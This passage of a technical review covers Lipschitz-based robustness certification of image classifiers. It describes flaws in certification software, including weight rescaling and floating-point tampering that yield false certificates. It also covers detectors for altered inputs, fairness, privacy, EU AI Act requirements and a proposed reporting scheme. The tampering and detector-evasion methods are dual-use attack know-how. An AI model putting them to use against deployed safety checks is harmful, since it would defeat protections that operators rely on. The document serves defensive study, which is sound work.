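The first flaw is in the power iteration. After each round the program divides a vector by its length, and it adds 10⁻⁹ to that length to avoid dividing by zero. This only causes harm when the weights are small. In a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one round shrinks a vector of length 1 to length 10⁻¹⁰, so the added number is ten times the length. The program then estimates the layer's constant as 0.94 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the true value of 10⁻⁵.

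Tobler and colleagues made this error much larger on a classifier of handwritten digits. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which does not meaningfully change the true constants. The software then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images had a correct answer and a certified radius of at least 1.58. They found a successful attack within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

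The second flaw is that when several classes tied for the top score, the software ignored all of them in looking for the closest rival. If all ten scores were equal, it therefore certified the input at any radius, even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs. The third flaw is a rounding error that made the software compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 when weights were near 10⁻³⁸, so it certified every input.

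Tobler's team wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The program computes with exact fractions, so no rounding goes unnoticed. It also estimates the spectral norm with Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above, instead of power iteration, which approaches it from below.

Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. For the matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second, the Frobenius norm is √9.25, or 3.04. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose squares the stretch factors to 9 and 0.25, and the square root of the new Frobenius norm is 3.0006. Further rounds bring the estimate closer to the spectral norm, 3, always from above. Stopping early therefore makes a certified radius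 smaller than it could be, but the certificate still holds.

On a small CIFAR-10 network, the verified program had a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141, only 0.22 points below the figure from the unverified software. Computing the bound took 19 hours, but each prediction after that took about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) asked whether a Lipschitz bound might be loose enough to cover floating-point rounding errors.

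The slack does not always prevent false certificates, which are pairs of inputs that the verified certifier guarantees will get the same answer but the real network classifies differently. Murray searched for them using the standard 32-bit format and found them on all three of Tobler's networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally test, such as 0.3 for digits, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

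Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so a value of 1.03 becomes 1,000,001 after the addition and 1 after the subtraction, and the 0.03 is lost. The tampered network was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar tampering produced 204 false certificates on pictures of clothing and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss some false certificates.

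A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still fall on opposite sides of a rounding step, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the exact network's constant and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. The margin must then exceed the change allowed by the constant plus the change allowed for rounding. With this check, the certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and it certified nothing on the tampered networks at the usual radii.

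The table gives the certified accuracy of the untampered networks, in percent. For the last column, Murray measured the rounding errors before deployment by running the network at higher precision, which gives a smaller allowance.

| Dataset | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
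| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The allowance does not reduce what the method certifies with 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers the method certifies nothing. This is a concern for large models. LipNeXt, for example, trains in bfloat16, which is less precise than the 16-bit format Murray tested. Murray's certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

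Murray also cut the time needed to compute the CIFAR-10 bound from many hours to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracking its rounding errors. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind this method, but the results came from an unverified Python implementation, which could in principle contain the kind of bug that Tobler's team found in Leino's.

### What stability leaves out

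A stable answer can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the truth while the system is running, and that no current method comes close to this.

The chosen distance can also be a poor measure of how much a change matters. If a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves sideways by one pixel on a black background, 40 pixel values change by 1. That is a Euclidean distance of 6.3, or 21 times the usual radius for digits, yet the picture still shows a 1. In a scanned prescription for 2.5 mg, the decimal point might be a single faint pixel, 0.25 darker than the paper. Erasing it moves the image by only 0.25 but changes the dose to 25 mg. A network with a certified radius of 0.3 on this scan provably gives the same output with or without the decimal point.

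Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main objection is that attacked inputs can have certificates too. Suppose a photograph of a stop sign lies 0.3 from the decision boundary and an attacker can move it by 0.5. The attacker can push it 0.2 past the boundary, where the network may certify the wrong answer with a radius of up to 0.2. An operator therefore can't tell from a certified answer whether anyone has altered the input.

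Certificates may help an attacker, because a published radius shows where not to look for a successful attack. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that engineers who hear the word "guaranteed" will drop other protections. Those protections are still needed, because certificates based on the usual distance measures rarely cover rotated or shifted images and don't address stolen models or hidden backdoors. In their view, an operator can reliably act only on a missing certificate.

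An operator can use a missing certificate as a reason to refuse an input. Suppose the operator assumes that attackers can move an input by at most ε, and refuses every input whose certified radius is below ε. If the system answers an altered input, that input's certified radius is at least ε. The original is no more than ε away, so it would have got the same answer. With ε = 0.5, the system refuses the altered stop sign, whose radius is at most 0.2. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers who stay within the certified distance.

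Two years earlier, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) made the broader case for certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (ℓp is the family of distances that includes the Euclidean one). They argue that proofs, including checks that refuse an input while the system is running, offer a way out of the cycle in which each new defence falls to a new attack. They accept that real attackers need not limit themselves to small ℓp changes. But nobody can write down a formula for "looks the same to a person", and they regard robustness to small ℓp changes as a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. They also concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that many deploy vulnerable models anyway.

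The minimum-requirement argument is persuasive for most photographs, but it fails for the prescription, where robustness to a change of 0.3 is the fault. Refusing uncertified inputs also means losing correct answers. The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 is only 41.2%, so a system that refused uncertified photographs would withhold more than a quarter of its correct answers. The argument also depends on the choice of ε, which an engineer might be able to justify for a sensor with a known maximum error, but which is much harder to justify for a person putting a sticker on a road sign.

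### Flagging altered inputs without retraining

Refusing uncertified inputs requires a useful Lipschitz bound, which most classifiers in use don't have. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to apply the idea to existing classifiers without retraining them.

Their guarantee compares two margins. Suppose the original photograph has a margin of M in favour of "cat", and the altered one has a margin of M̂ in favour of "dog". Between the two, the gap between the cat and dog scores has to swing by at least M + M̂. If the network's constant is L and the attack has size at most ε, the gap can move by at most √2 · L · ε. Therefore

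M̂ ≤ √2 · L · ε − M.

The operator doesn't know M, but M is never negative, so a successful attack within ε has a margin of at most √2 · L · ε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin that small therefore catches every successful attack within ε.

Zhang's team tried this on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network. The detector caught every attack, as it is guaranteed to, but it also refused 10.5% of genuine images at ε = 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1. The team reports more false alarms, 22.0% at ε = 0.1, for a detector that uses SortNet's own method to compute certified radii and refuses images with a radius below ε. The two rules are identical if they use the same bound and the same conversion from margin to radius. The difference probably comes from how each calculation converts margins, so it doesn't show that one rule is better.

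For ordinary classifiers, Zhang and colleagues replace L with a local estimate. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step attack on the incoming image, staying within ε of it, and estimates L by dividing the fall in margin by √2 · ε. It refuses the image if the margins before and after the attack add up to at most √2 · ε times this estimate. The multiplication cancels the division, so the threshold is just the fall in margin. For example, if the margin falls from 3 to 1, the sum is 4 and the threshold is 2, so the image passes, but if it falls from 3 to −1, the sum is 2 and the threshold is 4, so the image is refused. The detector therefore refuses an image exactly when the attack changes the predicted class, and the Lipschitz estimate does not affect the decision.

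That is still a sensible test, because an altered image always lies near one with a different answer (the original), and a short search will often find such an image. But the detector can miss an attack if the search fails.

The second detector also looks for a nearby point with a larger margin and uses it to estimate the slope. The table shows its results in percent. VGG16 classifies CIFAR-10 images, and the other two networks classify ImageNet photographs. One of these two, ViT-B/16, is a transformer, for which a global bound is usually unavailable.

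| Network | Attack size | Attacks caught | Genuine images refused | Attacks that met the certificate's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 75.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 78.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 9.4 | 63.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8 | 53.5 | 76.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 3.6 | 63.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.0 | 99.3 | 26.6 | 77.5 |

The percentage in the last column describes a set of test attacks. For these networks, the guarantee covers an attack only if the local estimate is large enough, and how large it has to be depends on the original image. Researchers have that image in a test, but an operator doesn't, so an operator can't use this condition to check whether the guarantee covers a particular input.

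The figure also depends on the attacker. Zhang's team attacked their own detectors by making the margin of the wrong answer as large as possible. On ResNet-50 at a size of 0.1, the second detector still caught 99.0% of these attacks, but the share that met the condition fell from 63.8% to 11.6%. Estimating the slope from several searches raised that share to 92.6%, with slightly more false alarms. A more direct attack would be to look for altered images on which the detector's own short search fails.

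False alarms may be the bigger practical problem. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 is an attack of size 0.1, and the system uses the second detector with ResNet-50. Out of 100,000 photographs, it would refuse nearly all of the 100 attacks and about 9,400 genuine photographs, so roughly 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. Adversarial training lowers the false alarm rate on VGG16 at size 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, but it means retraining the classifier after all.

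### Who decides what counts as similar

For images, researchers mostly use Euclidean distance because it is convenient. When a system makes decisions about people, it is more obvious that choosing a distance is a judgement. Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define individual fairness as treating similar people similarly, and write it as a Lipschitz condition. If M(x) gives the probabilities of each outcome for person x, then

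D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y,

where D measures the difference between the probabilities and d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand.

Suppose a bank counts an income difference of £50,000 as a distance of 1. Two applicants whose incomes differ by £1,000 are then 0.02 apart, so their chances of getting a loan can differ by at most 2 percentage points. If the bank adds 0.5 to the distance when applicants live in different postcodes, and these two do, their chances can differ by up to 52 points. The bank can satisfy the condition with either distance. Dwork and colleagues assume that someone supplies a suitable distance for each task, and say it should ideally be open to public discussion. A suitable distance doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a bank that gives every applicant the same 10% chance satisfies the condition whatever the distance.

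Lipschitz constants also appear in private training, but there they bound how fast the loss changes with the weights. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the trained model. The usual method shortens each example's gradient to at most some length C, averages the gradients, and adds random noise in proportion to C. With C = 1 and 1,000 examples, replacing one example moves the average by at most 0.002, which the noise can hide. If the loss is already C-Lipschitz in the weights, no gradient is longer than C and the shortening step is unnecessary. A small Lipschitz constant with respect to the input doesn't guarantee this limit on gradient length. For the score w · x, the constant is ‖w‖ with respect to the input and ‖x‖ with respect to the weights, so with weights of length 1 and an image of length 30, the two constants are 1 and 30.

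### What law and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take steps to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't specify a distance, a radius or a method of proof, so it doesn't require a Lipschitz bound, but it doesn't rule one out as evidence.

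ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, is more relevant. It describes how to use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to assess the robustness of neural networks. A proven Lipschitz bound seems to fit this approach because it covers every input in a region, unlike an estimate from sampled slopes. But a formal method doesn't determine how large the region should be for a particular product, so the developer would still have to justify the distance and the radius. Following an international standard also doesn't by itself create the presumption of compliance that the Act gives to harmonised European standards.

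### A reporting scheme

A developer who wants to use a Lipschitz bound as evidence could report five things.

1. The distance, with its units, and the size of some changes that the system will meet in use, such as sensor noise or a shift of one pixel. The developer should also look for small changes that ought to alter the answer, like the missing decimal point.
2. The bound, how the developer computed it, and whether it is a proven upper bound. This entry should give the number format in which the deployed network runs and say whether the bound allows for rounding. The steepest slope that anyone has found belongs next to it.
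3. The distribution of margins, each divided by √2 · L so that rescaling the scores makes no difference. Separate figures for right and wrong answers would show how many of the errors are stable.
4. Certified accuracy at several radii, together with ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the strongest known attack.
5. A comparison of the certified radii with failures observed in use.

For the fourth item, Massena and colleagues distinguish how much damage an attack of a given size can do from how large an attack must be to do a given amount of damage. In a million-pixel street scene where every pixel has a certified radius of 0.01, for example, changing 1% of the labels takes an attack of size at least 1. An engineer who knows how many wrong pixels the car can tolerate will find the second measure more useful.

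The fifth item needs a log of failures. For each failure, the developer finds the closest input with the same true label that the system classified correctly, such as the previous frame of a video, and measures the distance between the two. If the failure lies within the certified radius of the correctly classified input, the certificate is false, and the proof, the program or the arithmetic contains a mistake. If nearly all failures lie far outside the certified radii, the certificates may all be true, but they don't cover the failures that occur in use.

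The developer can also use the log to check whether a small certified radius is a useful warning, by sorting the logged inputs into five equal groups by radius and comparing their error rates. If the rate is 12% in the group with the smallest radii and 1% in the group with the largest, the radius helps to predict mistakes. The developer should run the same test with softmax confidence, because confidence is available without any bound. With two classes and a single global constant, both measures depend only on the margin and rank the inputs identically, so only a local bound, which varies between inputs, could predict mistakes better than confidence does.
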